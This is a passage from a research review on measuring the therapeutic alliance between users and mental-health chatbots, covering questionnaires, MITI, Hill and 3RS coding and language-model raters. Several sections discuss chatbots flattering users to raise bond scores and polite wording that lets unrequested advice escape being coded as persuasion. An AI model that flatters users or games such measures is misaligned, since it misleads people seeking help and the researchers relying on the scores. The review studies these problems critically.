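Alliance scores may also depend on whether the assistant speaks or writes. In Limbic's *voice based ai therapy agents build stronger therapeutic relationships* (2025), a company study, 30 adults each had one short text conversation and one short voice conversation with an AI agent that had the same instructions both times. The voice version got higher alliance scores. People may say more when they talk aloud, and so get better replies. But if a pleasant voice is enough to raise the score, an assistant that gives early advice aloud could outscore one that asks good questions in writing.

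### Questionnaires rewritten for software

Replacing one word does not make a questionnaire about therapists suitable for apps. Henson, Wisniewski and colleagues (2019) made this point in *Digital mental health apps and the therapeutic alliance*. Their search had found only five relevant studies, none of which had measured people's alliance with an app. They proposed the Digital Working Alliance Inventory (D-WAI), the six-item scale that the Belgian survey later used, which has two items for each of Bordin's three parts.

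The total score is fairly reliable. Its internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.73 among the Belgian students and 0.83 among the public. *Engagement With Meditation Apps* (Adams, Davies and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.85 in a 2023 survey of 536 people. The subscales were less reliable in that survey, at 0.77 for goals, 0.68 for bond and only 0.40 for tasks.

An alpha of 0.40 for two items means that they correlate at only about 0.25, while an alpha of 0.85 for all six items implies an average correlation of about 0.49 between any two. The two task items are therefore less closely related than items on the scale typically are, and averaging them does not give a meaningful task score. This is a problem for studying early advice, which should damage agreement on tasks before other parts of the alliance. The low correlation may be partly due to the use of meditation apps, where the only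 real task is to meditate. Still, researchers should check the task items before using the D-WAI to study early advice in chatbots.

The Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure goes further than shortened versions of the WAI-SR by dropping some items from a therapy questionnaire and adding new ones. Its 25 items cover bond, partnership, confidence, openness and the client's own initiative. Openness could be useful for studying early advice, because a user who immediately gets a list of tips may stop explaining. The 21 remaining Clare users gave it an average of 4.96 out of 7 after eight weeks, up from 4.73 after four, but the increase mostly disappeared in an analysis that used everyone's available answers.

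The eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory keeps goals, tasks and bond as one subscale and adds three more. The new ones measure whether users feel connected to someone or something in the program, whether the program makes them feel accountable, and how much they have emotionally invested in their goals. *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory* (Ashur, Saar and colleagues, 2025) looked for these themes in what parents wrote about an online parenting course. The questions the parents answered didn't mention alliance, and neither did the interviewer in a smaller set of interviews.

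Of 64 parents, 80% wrote about something that fits the task theme, 58% about feeling connected, 33% about accountability and 11% about goals, but none mentioned a bond. The questions asked how parents' reactions to their children had changed, which would naturally bring up tasks, and the course had no chatbot to bond with. Still, the result suggests that people may agree with a questionnaire statement about mutual respect without ever having thought of the program that way. Ashur and colleagues cite "The program and I respect each other" as awkward wording that may lead users to imagine feelings that aren't there. Wysa users rated almost the same statement higher than any other. These interviews and written comments concern the scale's content and don't measure its reliability.

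The newest instrument was designed for chatbots from the start. The CHI 2026 map's summary of *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance* describes a four-week study in which 56 people used the chatbots Wysa and Youper. Their answers fell into two groups, one about emotional support and one about help towards goals. Trust and satisfaction seemed to result from these rather than cause them. The summary gives no reliability figures and describes the instrument as exploratory. A sample of 56 people is also small for deciding how many dimensions a questionnaire has.

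Two dimensions would make sense, though. Goal and task scores were hard to separate in human therapy too, and a user who gets useless advice is likely to rate both low. For studying early advice, one reliable score for "help towards my goals" might be more useful than separate goal and task scores that can't be distinguished.

### Can flattery earn a high bond score?

On the four bond items in the WAI-SR, clients rate whether the helper likes, respects and appreciates them, and whether it cares about them even when they do things it doesn't approve of. An assistant that praised everything a user wrote could score well on the first three. The fourth is harder to rate if the assistant never disapproves, because the user can't find out whether it would still care. Wysa users nevertheless gave the fourth item 3.86.

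Flattery could raise scores on the goal subscale as well as the bond subscale, since an assistant that endorses any goal gives its users no reason to report disagreement.

Cadena, Walther and Brünahl argue that alliance predicts recovery in human therapy partly because therapists also challenge their clients, and a good bond lets the relationship survive the disagreement. Users could then give the same bond score to a chatbot that avoids disagreement, without the challenges that help make that score a useful predictor of recovery.

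The argument is plausible, but none of these studies varied how flattering an assistant was and then measured alliance. The indirect evidence is mixed. In the Belgian survey, 12 members of the public volunteered agreeableness as a reason for using chatbots, and one described them as liberating and safe "because they never judge". Wysa scored highest on respect and lowest on clarity about change, which is also what one would expect from a pleasant helper of limited use.

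However, users gave Clare almost the same scores for goals, tasks and bond in the first week. Some Belgian respondents also listed flattery among their bad experiences, so flattery may lower the bond score among users who notice it. Refraining from judgement is also different from flattery. A good therapist doesn't judge either, and people often need that before they will talk about something shameful.

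A measurement invariance test would not settle this, because flattery might make people feel a stronger alliance without changing how they answer an item at a given strength of alliance. The items would then work the same way for chatbots and therapists, and the test would show no problem. An experiment could compare two assistants that gave the same advice, only one of which flattered. If the flattering one scored higher, better help could not explain the increase.

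People also differ in what makes them feel a bond. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, had 26 students use two chatbots for two weeks each. Woebot led the conversation and gave advice, while Wysa mostly listened and let the user choose the topic. Eighteen of the students reported at least a light bond with one of them, and neither style did better overall. Whether students felt a bond depended partly on caring replies and freedom from judgement, and partly on how useful they found the advice and whether they preferred to lead or be led.

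Advice that works can strengthen a bond, so it's hard to dismiss the bond score as a measure of flattery alone. For the same reason, the score isn't a simple test for early advice. A user who likes being led might feel closer to an assistant that starts with a plan.

### Replacing "alliance" with "nexus"

Cadena and colleagues propose replacing the word "alliance" with "digital therapeutic nexus" for most conversations with AI. By "nexus" they mean a connection between things of different kinds, and they divide it into three levels.

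At the informational level, the system answers factual questions or gives instructions, such as the steps of a breathing exercise. At the supportive level, it responds to feelings and asks some follow-up questions, but its guidance is general and it avoids confrontation. At the transformational level, it uses the person's history, challenges them when appropriate, and detects and repairs strains in the relationship. Cadena and colleagues place all current systems at the first two levels and would allow alliance questionnaires only at the third.

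In their example, a user says that she hasn't slept well since her divorce, can't focus at work and fears that everyone is tired of her. A supportive system reassures her and lists things she could do. A transformational system first explores her experience of the divorce, her earlier relationships and her current support, and then works out a plan with her. Much of the difference is whether the system explores her situation before giving advice, so the distinction is closely related to the problem of early advice.

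The proposal usefully requires researchers to look at what happened in a conversation before they interpret a user's score. A score of 4 for agreement on goals means more if the transcript shows that the assistant asked about those goals. The checklist for assigning levels could help, though Cadena and colleagues leave it to others to validate.

However, it is too strict as a rule about when to measure. A top-level system must be able to work without human supervision, which has no obvious bearing on whether a user and an assistant agree about what to do. The checklist also includes signs that the user was uncomfortable when challenged and later got over it, which can be absent from a good conversation. And if researchers could use the questionnaires only with top-level systems, they could not use them to find out whether a lower-level system was improving.

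A new name would not change the answers people give, either. A more modest solution is to keep the questionnaire and call the result "perceived alliance", as Schäfer and colleagues do in their follow-up. This term leaves open what the assistant contributes, so researchers could read the score alongside the transcript without first deciding whether the relationship counts as an alliance.

Cadena and colleagues also raise a problem with using these scores to choose between assistants. Users might leave when a chatbot challenges them. If so, making an assistant more helpful by having it ask harder questions could lower its bond score, at least for a while.

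### Would an early fix lower the score?

The woman who got seven tips for better sleep is a test case for the questionnaire. Her bond scores might not change, because the reply was kind. Her score on the task item about being clearer on how to change could even go up, since she now has a list of changes. Her score should be low on the item about new ways of looking at her problem, because the tips don't address her mother or her brother. It should also be low on the item about whether they are working on the problem in the right way, because she knows she can't move the phone and has already given up coffee. Her scores might also fall on two goal items, one about what is important to work on and the other about what kind of change would be good for her.

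Studies that report only an overall alliance score could therefore easily miss the effect of a bad fit. Suppose the bad fit lowers two task items by one point each and leaves the other items unchanged. The task score would fall by 0.5, but the total by only 0.17. If answers vary as much as they did among Wysa users, a study would need about 45 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in the task score, and about 370 per group to detect it in the total. If the goal items fell too, the fall in the total would be somewhat easier to detect.

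A low task score would still not show that advice came too early, because too little advice can also lower it, as happened with the Chinese counselling client. If the woman answers the questionnaire right after thanking the assistant, she may be as polite there as she was in the chat. A week later, she might judge the tips by whether they worked, which depends on much besides the conversation.

The questionnaire also misses problems that the user doesn't notice, and better wording can't fix this. The woman can mark the tips down because she knows why they don't fit. Another user might be sleeping badly because of a new medicine she never thought to mention. The same seven tips would seem sensible to her, and she could honestly give every task item a 5. A person or language model scoring the alliance from the transcript could at least see that the assistant had asked no questions.

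## Which coding systems can detect advice that comes too early?

A coder reading a transcript can see that an assistant gave advice before asking anything, but the main coding systems have no label for this. The MITI counts what a helper does, the psychologist Clara Hill's categories sort a helper's sentences into types, and the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS) rates signs of strain between helper and client. To detect early advice, researchers have to combine such codes with the position of the advice in the conversation and record whether the user asked for it.

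### What the MITI counts

The MITI measures how well a clinician practises motivational interviewing. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, ask coders to tally ten kinds of behaviour in a recording, including questions, simple and complex reflections, giving information, persuading and confronting. Coders also give four overall ratings from 1 to 5, starting each at 3 and moving up or down. Two of these concern the client's talk for and against change. The others are partnership (how far the clinician shares power with the client) and empathy (how much the clinician tries to understand the client's point of view, and how well).

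The tallies don't show when anything happened. Coders also normally work from a random 20-minute segment of the session. This is a sensible way to sample a clinician's general skill, but a segment that starts at minute 25 can't show whether the clinician gave advice at minute 2. Advice at the start of the segment may also look abrupt even though it followed 25 minutes of careful questions. When studying AI assistants, researchers can avoid this problem by coding the whole conversation.

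The overall ratings come closer to detecting early advice. A clinician who often shows the righting reflex, or who lays out the plan of action for the client, scores 1 on partnership. A clinician who asks only for facts scores 1 on empathy, so five questions about bedroom temperature would not raise an assistant's empathy score. Warmth doesn't count as empathy either, so a kind reply with seven ill-fitting tips should score low on both ratings. But each rating covers the whole conversation, and a clinician who explored well and then argued with the client at the end could also get a low partnership score.

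Moyers and colleagues suggest thresholds for competent practice:

| Measure | Fair | Good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of partnership and empathy | 3.5 | 4 |
| Average of the two ratings on change | 3 | 4 |
| Reflections per question | 1 | 2 |
| Share of reflections that are complex | 40% | 50% |

According to the MITI manual, its thresholds are based on expert opinion and have no validity data to support them. The manual sets no threshold for persuading or confronting, so the MITI offers no standard for how much unrequested advice is too much.

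The MITI also requires a change goal, such as drinking less, which coders must know before they start. Moyers and colleagues consider the MITI of limited value when the client is making a decision, when the clinician wants to stay neutral, or when the clinician is only building a relationship or finding a focus. Many personal conversations with assistants are like this. A widower who wants to talk about his wife may have nothing to change, and an assistant shouldn't steer someone who is deciding whether to leave a marriage. An assistant that spent three replies finding out what kept the woman awake could score low on encouraging talk of change, even if those were the right replies. Researchers could drop the two ratings on change, but they would then be using only part of the instrument.

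Many of the manual's rules exist to help coders agree. Splitting speech too finely makes agreement harder, so a coder who is unsure whether to split a passage leaves it whole. A coder who can't decide between "persuade" and "giving information" chooses "giving information". These defaults should make the counts more repeatable, but they also leave doubtful cases of advice uncounted.

### How polite wording hides advice

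The MITI distinguishes persuading without permission, which it discourages, from persuading with permission. Coders label tips and solutions "persuade" when nothing signals that the client is free to ignore them. Advice counts as given with permission if the client asks what to do, the clinician asks before advising, or the wording leaves the client free to disregard it. Permission can come before, during or after the advice, and can last for several minutes.

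An assistant can meet this standard with one polite phrase. If it had introduced the seven tips with "Take whatever suits you", a coder could have marked them all as persuasion with permission. Impersonal wording can keep advice from being coded as persuasion at all. In one of the manual's examples, a clinician calls cardiac rehabilitation the best choice "for most people in your situation", and coders label this as giving information. If the clinician calls it the best choice "for you", coders label it "persuade" instead.

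Under these rules, a list that begins "Many people find that..." might therefore contain no persuasion, even though the assistant still has no information about the woman's phone. So the count of advice without permission partly measures tone, and is a poor guide to whether a helper has explored the problem.

### Hill's helping skills

Hill and her colleague Karen O'Brien divide helping into exploration, insight and action stages. Their Helping Skills System assigns each sentence a helper says to a category, such as open question, restatement, reflection of feelings, interpretation, information or direct guidance. The model is well suited to studying premature problem-solving because direct guidance belongs mainly to the action stage.

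The labels describe the type of response, not its merit. *Counseling discourse as a speech event*, which revised an earlier version of Hill's categories, kept the principle of classifying responses "without regard to their quality". "Leave your phone outside the bedroom" is coded as direct guidance whether it would solve the problem or cut a carer off from her mother's monitor.

Researchers often turn the labels into proportions. In *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training*, two psychology students coded each sentence of participants' responses to a video test. The researchers then divided the number of exploration skills, such as paraphrasing and asking questions, by the total number of skills used. The coders agreed closely, with intraclass correlations from 0.79 to 0.99. This statistic approaches 1 when differences between coders are small compared with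 differences between the people they code. Agreement may be lower for real conversations, where a sentence can depend on what the client said ten minutes earlier.

A proportion leaves out the order of events, and order clearly affected how students rated the advice in Feng's experiment. A helper who asks three questions and gives one tip scores 75% for exploration skills, whether the tip comes first or last.

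*Nonprofessional Peer Support to Improve Mental Health*, a trial of an online course in peer counselling, used a system based on Hill's work that has a useful extra code. Coders put each sentence-like unit into one of six categories, such as restatement or open-ended question, and also labelled it "influencing" if the helper was trying to solve the problem or change how the other person felt. "Have you thought of asking your brother?" would count as a closed question and as influencing. Without the second label, a coder would record it only as a question, and a researcher might mistake it for exploration. But "I'm sure your brother will come round" would also count as influencing, so the code mixes early advice with false reassurance.

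Researchers can use Hill's labels to study the order of responses if they keep the labels in sequence. *Psychotherapy Process in the Exploration Stage* (Goates-Jones, 2004), a thesis that Hill supervised, matched each therapist response with the client's next response. Clients were more likely to talk about their inner experience after an open question about feelings or a reflection of feelings. This kind of analysis shows what follows a response, but detecting early advice requires examining everything that came before the first solution.

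### Looking for strain instead

The 3RS is designed to detect ruptures, which bad advice may cause. Coders divide a session into five-minute segments and rate each one for withdrawal (one person moving away from the other), confrontation (one moving against the other), attempts at repair, and how well the two are working together. Rupture ratings run from 1 to 5, and *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy* explains that a 3 already means a clear, "textbook" rupture.

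The system's list of warning signs is useful for conversations with assistants. One sign of withdrawal is deference, where a client goes along with something without really agreeing. "Thanks, I'll try that" might be an example, though it might equally be sincere. If the woman had replied that the phone had to stay in her room, a coder might have recorded this as rejecting the suggestion, a form of confrontation.

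However, a rupture can have many causes, and early advice doesn't always produce one. A user who gives up and closes the window may leave no sign of strain in the transcript, and a user who believes the bad advice will leave none. Questions can also cause strain. *You can't really have a relationship with them*, a case study of an adolescent who dropped out of therapy, takes its title from the complaint that "they just ask you questions". We can't tell from one client how common this reaction is, but this case is a reason not to treat every question as an improvement.

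Trained coders can use the 3RS consistently. In the dropout study, agreement between two coders, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 for the therapist's confrontations to 1 for the client's withdrawals. The training can also be fairly short. The four graduate students who coded for *Interpersonal Problems* had three three-hour sessions, partly spent on well-known films of a client called Gloria talking to Carl Rogers and Fritz Perls.

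The 3RS records timing only to the nearest five minutes. *A topological data analysis method for revealing dynamic changes in psychotherapy microprocesses* shortened the segments to 30 seconds. Average agreement was 0.60 for confrontation and 0.50 for withdrawal, which is above the study's benchmark of 0.40 but low by the standards of most coding research. These figures are for several coders' averaged ratings, so a single coder would be less reliable. If two people rated each session, for example, the figures for one coder would be about 0.43 and 0.33. More precise timing seems to make the coding less reliable.

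Minutes are also a poor unit for a text conversation, because a user can take an hour to reply. Coding each message makes more sense. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 3RS's signs to chatbot dialogues of about five turns.

### Systems that keep the order

Two coding systems related to the MITI preserve the order of a conversation. Houck, Moyers and colleagues' *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5* has coders label every utterance by both counsellor and client, in order. Martin, Moyers and colleagues designed the *Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE)* specifically to study how one person's words follow from the other's.

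With a record like this, a researcher can find the first piece of advice and count the questions and reflections before it, but this requires the extra work of labelling everything the client says. To study only early advice, it would take less work to use the MITI's labels for the helper and note the turn in which each one occurs. With any of these records, a researcher still needs a rule for deciding whether advice came too early, and an example shows why that rule is hard to write.

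### A conversation coded line by line

Suppose the woman's conversation had lasted eight turns, and the assistant had begun with three tips instead of seven. In turn 1 she writes 14 words, saying only that she has slept badly since her mother moved in and is worn out. In turn 3 she replies that she falls asleep easily, and that the phone has to stay because it is the monitor for her mother's room. In turn 5 she explains that her mother has dementia and tries to leave the house at night, and that her brother has stopped answering calls. In turn 7 she chooses to talk about the nights first. Her four messages total 64 words. The table shows everything the assistant writes.

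| Turn | Assistant's words | MITI code | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | "You sound worn out." | Simple reflection | Exploration |
| 2 | "Try keeping a fixed bedtime, avoiding coffee after noon and leaving your phone outside the bedroom." | Persuade | Solution |
| 2 | "How long do you take to fall asleep?" | Question | Exploration |
| 4 | "So part of you is on duty all night." | Complex reflection | Exploration |
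| 4 | "What happens when she wakes?" | Question | Exploration |
| 6 | "You're doing two people's work, and your brother has gone quiet." | Complex reflection | Exploration |
| 6 | "Shall we start with the nights or with him?" | Seeking collaboration | Exploration |
| 8 | "If it suits you, a sensor on the front door could wake you only when she opens it." | Persuade with permission | Solution |

The first solution comes in turn 2, the assistant's first reply. Only one exploratory act comes before it, the remark that she sounds worn out, and she can't respond to it before she gets the tips. A stricter measure would count only the exploratory acts that the user has answered before the first solution, and here that count is zero. The question at the end of turn 2 is reasonable, but her answer comes too late to affect the tips.

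The conversation looks better on the usual summary scores. The assistant makes three reflections and asks two questions, a ratio of 1.5, which lies between the thresholds for fair and good practice. (The question about where to start doesn't count, because the MITI has a separate code for seeking collaboration.) Two of the three reflections (67%) are complex, well above the threshold for good practice. The talk-to-listen ratio, which Fonseca and colleagues calculate by dividing the assistant's words by the user's, is 80 divided by 64, or 1.25, so the assistant talks somewhat more than the user. None of these three figures shows what went wrong in turn 2.

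Moving the three tips to the end of turn 8 shows the problem with these ratios. The table below compares the original conversation with that version and with one in which the woman ends her first message with "Just give me some tips."

| Measure | Original | Tips moved to turn 8 | Tips requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn of first solution | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Exploratory acts before it | 1 | 6 | 1 |
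| Exploratory acts answered before it | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Advice without permission | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflections per question | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Complex reflections | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Talk-to-listen ratio | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

Moving the tips changes none of the three ratios, because they depend only on totals. The measures of position improve sharply, and no advice is coded as given without permission anymore, because "If it suits you" now applies to the tips as well as the sensor.

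But the tip about the phone is worse in turn 8, because by then the woman has told the assistant that the phone is a monitor. Measures of position can detect advice that comes before exploration, but not advice that ignores what the user has said. To detect that, a coder has to compare each suggestion with the user's earlier turns.

Early advice can also bring out information. In the original version, the woman mentions the monitor because the tip about her phone was wrong. A user who readily corrects the assistant may lose little from a bad first guess if the assistant then changes course, as it does here. This doesn't help a user who replies, "Thanks, I'll try that."

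### When the user asked for a fix

If the woman asks for tips, her request counts as permission under the MITI, so the count of advice without permission falls from 1 to 0. The first solution still comes in turn 2, before she has answered any exploratory acts. A researcher who relied on position alone would therefore record the same error as in the original, although the assistant had done what the woman asked.

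The zero for advice without permission could mislead in the opposite direction. She asked for advice, so it would be unfair to call the tips an imposition, but she still can't move the phone. A study should record whether the user asked for advice and analyse the conversations with such requests separately. It should also have a separate rating for whether the advice fits the user's situation.

The talk-to-listen ratio falls slightly, from 1.25 to 1.16, only because her request adds five words to her side. The ratio could be very misleading in a shorter conversation. If she had written only "Just give me some tips for sleeping" and got a 70-word list, the ratio would be 10, even though the reply was a reasonable length. The reflection-to-question ratio would be undefined because the assistant would have asked no questions.

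Counting exploratory acts causes a similar problem when the user opens with 600 words, because good advice in the next turn would look premature. Coders could also record how many words the user writes before the first solution, which would be 14 in the original conversation and 600 in this one. Length is only a rough guide, since 600 words about the mother's furniture would not help much, but it would help coders choose which cases to read closely.

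### How much of a reply should get one code?

The second turn of the example contains a reflection, three tips and a question. Real replies can contain far more. In the Imperial College study, Fonseca and colleagues found that the models averaged roughly 280 to 590 words per turn. When turns are this long, the result can depend on which unit coders label.

Fonseca and colleagues applied the MITI with a language model that assigned at most one code to each turn. Under that rule, turn 2 of the example would be coded as a reflection, as persuasion or as a question, and the other two acts would not be recorded. The rule also made the percentage of complex reflections meaningless, because any turn containing a complex reflection counted as complex. The reported averages were therefore 100% for three of the models and 93% for Mistral-Medium. Fonseca and colleagues say the coding produced no simple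 reflections, which is hard to reconcile with the 93%. They treat the measure as showing only whether complex reflections were present, and leave it out of their overall score.

The reflection-to-question ratio has a related weakness. For Mistral-Medium, it could be calculated in only two of the seven conversations, because no questions were coded in the other five. Those replies may have contained no questions, but a single code for a whole reply could easily have hidden a question that came at the end, after five paragraphs of advice.

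Following the manual more closely would help, since it tells coders to label each complete thought, or utterance. But Moyers and colleagues also limit each code to one use per turn. They allow one reflection code per turn, and it must be "complex" if any of the reflections are. Suppose each of an assistant's reflections has a 50% chance of being complex, independently of the others. With one reflection per turn, about 50% of its coded reflections will be complex. With three per turn, the expected figure is

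1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

or about 88%. The assistant would clear the threshold for good practice easily just by writing longer replies, without listening any better.

Because of the same limit, seven tips count as one instance of persuasion, and four questions count as one question. This matters little when a counsellor speaks two or three sentences at a time, but an assistant's full page of suggestions counts the same as a single suggestion.

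Hill's system codes every sentence, so it counts all seven tips, but this makes the score depend on the length of the advice. A reply with one reflection, one question and seven single-sentence tips has two exploratory sentences out of nine, or 22%. Cutting six of the tips would raise that to two out of three, or 67%, although the advice would come just as early. A low percentage could mean early advice, long-winded advice or both. Coders also need a rule for whether a three-word bullet point counts as a sentence.

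It is probably best for coders to label each utterance, since one reply can do several things, but to count exploration by turns, since a user can only answer between turns. If an assistant asks four questions and gives seven tips in the same message, the user's answers can't shape those tips. Coders can record the number of tips separately as a measure of verbosity.

Fonseca and colleagues measured early advice more directly. Alongside the MITI, they used a counter of problematic behaviours, in which the judge marks each turn that shows premature problem-solving. The judge sees the full conversation, so it can take a six-hundred-word opening into account. But the count doesn't show how early the advice came or how much exploration the judge thought was enough, so if two judges disagreed, it would be hard to see why.

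A fixed cut-off, such as "no advice before the assistant's third reply", would be easier to apply consistently, but it would penalise quick answers to simple questions. It would also do little to separate good assistants from bad ones if nearly every assistant gave advice in its first reply. Fonseca and colleagues' 160-word limit for a long turn was similarly uninformative, because 89% of all the models' turns exceeded it.

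A more useful rule would flag the first solution for review when the user has answered no exploratory acts, has not asked for advice and has written little about the situation. A coder would then read the flagged passage and decide whether the advice was premature. The rule would flag the original conversation but not the one in which the woman asked for tips. But it would miss the version with the tips in turn 8, where the assistant told her to leave the phone outside even though she had already mentioned the monitor.

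## Can a language model do the rating?

A language model can rank counselling sessions by alliance strength moderately well, and better than the counsellors who led them can. Its scores for conversations with assistants are harder to trust. A model used as a rater (an LLM judge) may favour text that resembles its own. Clinicians also often disagree about what makes a good reply, so it is unclear whose opinion the judge should match.

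Researchers use LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive. In *Empirical Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), Chen, Swartz and colleagues had a model score 1,610 therapy sessions containing 243,407 turns. Checking its scores on small samples, such as 200 passages for rapport, took 27 trained students 15 to 17 hours each. Clinicians cost more. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), six of them received $300 an hour to compare replies to 100 questions.

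Researchers can check a language model's ratings against users' ratings, trained observers' codes, or later outcomes. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a model that predicted users' ratings perfectly would still miss every problem the users missed.

### Predicting clients' own ratings

CARE, the model that Li and colleagues built from the Chinese text-counselling sessions, predicts a client's answer to each of the 12 items on the WAI-SR and gives a reason. For each of the 9,516 answers in the 793 sessions, GPT-4o drafted an explanation from the transcript and the client's score, and one of two experienced counselling supervisors corrected it. Li and colleagues then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the scores and explanations, and tested it on clients whose sessions were not in the training data.

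The table compares its predictions with the clients' actual scores. The error is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. The last row, calculated from the spread of the clients' ratings, shows the error from giving every session the average score.

| Source of the rating | Correlation: goals | Tasks | Bond | Error: goals | Tasks | Bond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
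| Counsellors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.36 | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 2.03 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Same average score for everyone | – | – | – | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.86 |

CARE ranks sessions much better than the counsellors do, though the comparison is a little unfair because the counsellors rated the alliance as they saw it and weren't asked to guess the client's answers. GPT-4o also beat the counsellors without any extra training. GPT-4o was nearly as good as CARE on tasks, the part of the alliance that early advice should damage first.

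CARE's prediction errors are less impressive than its correlations. On goals, its error is barely smaller than it would be if every client were given the average score, and GPT-4o's error is about twice as large. CARE can therefore help researchers guess which of two sessions had the better alliance, but it is poor at predicting the score a particular client would give. The correlations are also probably a bit too high, because Li and colleagues used the same clients to choose the best version of the model and to report its accuracy.

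Training on explanations seems to have helped, since a version trained on scores alone reached correlations of only 0.45 for goals and tasks and 0.44 for bond. But the explanations are guesses made by people and a model that had already been given the score, so they don't establish why clients answered as they did.

CARE sometimes gave too much weight to a client's polite words and too little to their behaviour. One client arrived late and left early but wrote politely, and CARE predicted a high score for respect. Another praised the earlier counselling, then gave minimal replies and stopped taking part, and CARE relied too heavily on the praise. These mistakes are especially relevant to early advice, because a judge with the same weakness could easily take "Thanks, I'll try that" at face value.

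All of these sessions were with human counsellors. Clients may give different cues when they write to software, so CARE would need a new test before anyone used it to score assistants.

### Matching trained observers

*Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same counselling platform, compared models with observers instead. Three trained raters scored 79 sessions using the observer version of the WAI, in which someone else judges the alliance from the transcript. GPT-4's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.39 when its instructions contained only the questions, and at 0.50 when they described what each score should look like in a text conversation and required GPT-4 to cite evidence before scoring. General guidelines, such as "some evidence for", made almost no difference.

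Each model also rated every session three times. GLM-4, a Chinese model, gave nearly identical scores each time (intraclass correlations above 0.99), but matched the observers no better than GPT-4 did, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.47.

GPT-4 then scored the rest of the platform's sessions. Its alliance scores correlated at about 0.30 with clients' ratings of their own wellbeing, which is close to the usual correlation between alliance and outcome in human therapy. But the wellbeing questionnaire measured how clients were doing, not how much they had improved, so the correlation is only a weak check of the scores against outcomes.

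Chen and colleagues got somewhat higher agreement with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on transcripts of face-to-face therapy. They compared the model's scores with the average ratings of students who had some training in psychology. The correlation was 0.68 for rapport, measured with four bond items from the observer WAI, and 0.69 for exploration, which here covers questions and probes but not reflections. These figures show that the model can apply a scoring guide roughly as students do, which is a lower standard than expert judgement.

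Their results also support scoring exploration separately. In a statistical analysis of the therapists' behaviour, exploration separated from the other parts of empathy, such as reflecting and interpreting what the client said. A judge that gave a single score for empathy could therefore miss an assistant that reflects feelings well but asks no questions. Clients disclosed slightly more after turns that scored high on either empathy or exploration. However, the same model scored both the therapist and the client, so biases in its scoring may explain part of that link.

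The model did worse on feelings that people express indirectly. The students agreed well with one another about how anxious a client sounded (an intraclass correlation of 0.76), but the model's agreement with them was only 0.46. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model relies too much on explicit emotional words. It might not rate a user as distressed if she mentions only that her brother hasn't called back.

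### Labelling a rupture and repairing it

Lee and colleagues tested whether models could recognise a strained conversation and whether they could repair it. They wrote 21 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot, based on the 3RS manual. Fourteen contained one sign of rupture and seven contained two. Twenty-two mental health professionals and trainees each labelled seven of the 21 exchanges, giving 154 answers. ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 labelled all 21.

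With six categories to choose from, all three models chose the intended one every time, and the experts chose it 73.4% of the time. With 14 narrower labels, the models chose the intended one in 19 to 21 scenarios, and the experts chose it in 55.8% of their answers.

The models' higher scores don't mean that they understood the conversations better. The scenarios were based on the manual's definitions, which were also in the models' prompt, so the task was partly to match a text to the definition behind it. Experts who knew the 3RS well also did better than those who didn't (80.2% against 63.5%), while years of clinical experience made no clear difference. In one scenario, the intended label was defensiveness, but all seven experts who saw it chose minimal response. The answer key may be wrong in that case, and the models got full marks for matching it.

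Every scenario also contained a rupture, and the prompt told the models to identify its type. A model that found strain in every conversation would not have been scored lower for it. In real use, a judge has to decide whether anything is wrong, and that may be most of the difficulty. One expert pointed out that short answers might be a sign of disengagement or just how that client normally talks. The models tended to quote a phrase and assign it to a category without mentioning other explanations.

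The models then chose a repair strategy for each scenario and wrote the chatbot's next reply. The experts rated these replies at 2.99 out of 5 on average, or moderately effective. Claude's replies averaged 3.14, Gemini's 2.95 and ChatGPT's 2.88, but the overall difference between models was not statistically significant. Several experts thought the replies were a reasonable first move. Their most common complaint was premature problem-solving, with replies moving too quickly from acknowledging the strain to offering a solution. Gemini most often chose to change the task or goal, doing so in 11 of the 21 scenarios. The experts also used validation often, but they used it to lead into open questions about what had gone wrong.

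The prompt limited each reply to one sentence, which leaves little room to acknowledge a complaint, explore it and explain anything. The experts also didn't rate any replies written by clinicians, so we don't know whether a clinician's one-sentence reply would have scored above 2.99. The criticism of the replies' pace is still informative, because a single sentence can be a question.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, found a similar gap with a different test. GPT-5 ranked second of nine models at recognising and reasoning about emotions in both Chinese and English. But it ranked last in Chinese and second to last in English at responding to emotions in conversation. Lv and colleagues describe a "solution-output mode", in which models that recognise emotions accurately respond with stock sympathy and lists of options. When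 a user wrote that her husband had forgotten their anniversary, GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings and then offered frameworks for communicating with him.

A model that rushes to solutions in its own conversations might still notice when another model does, so it could still be a useful judge. Labelling textbook examples correctly isn't enough to show this. The model needs to be tested on ordinary conversations, including good ones.

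### When simulated counselling outscores the real thing

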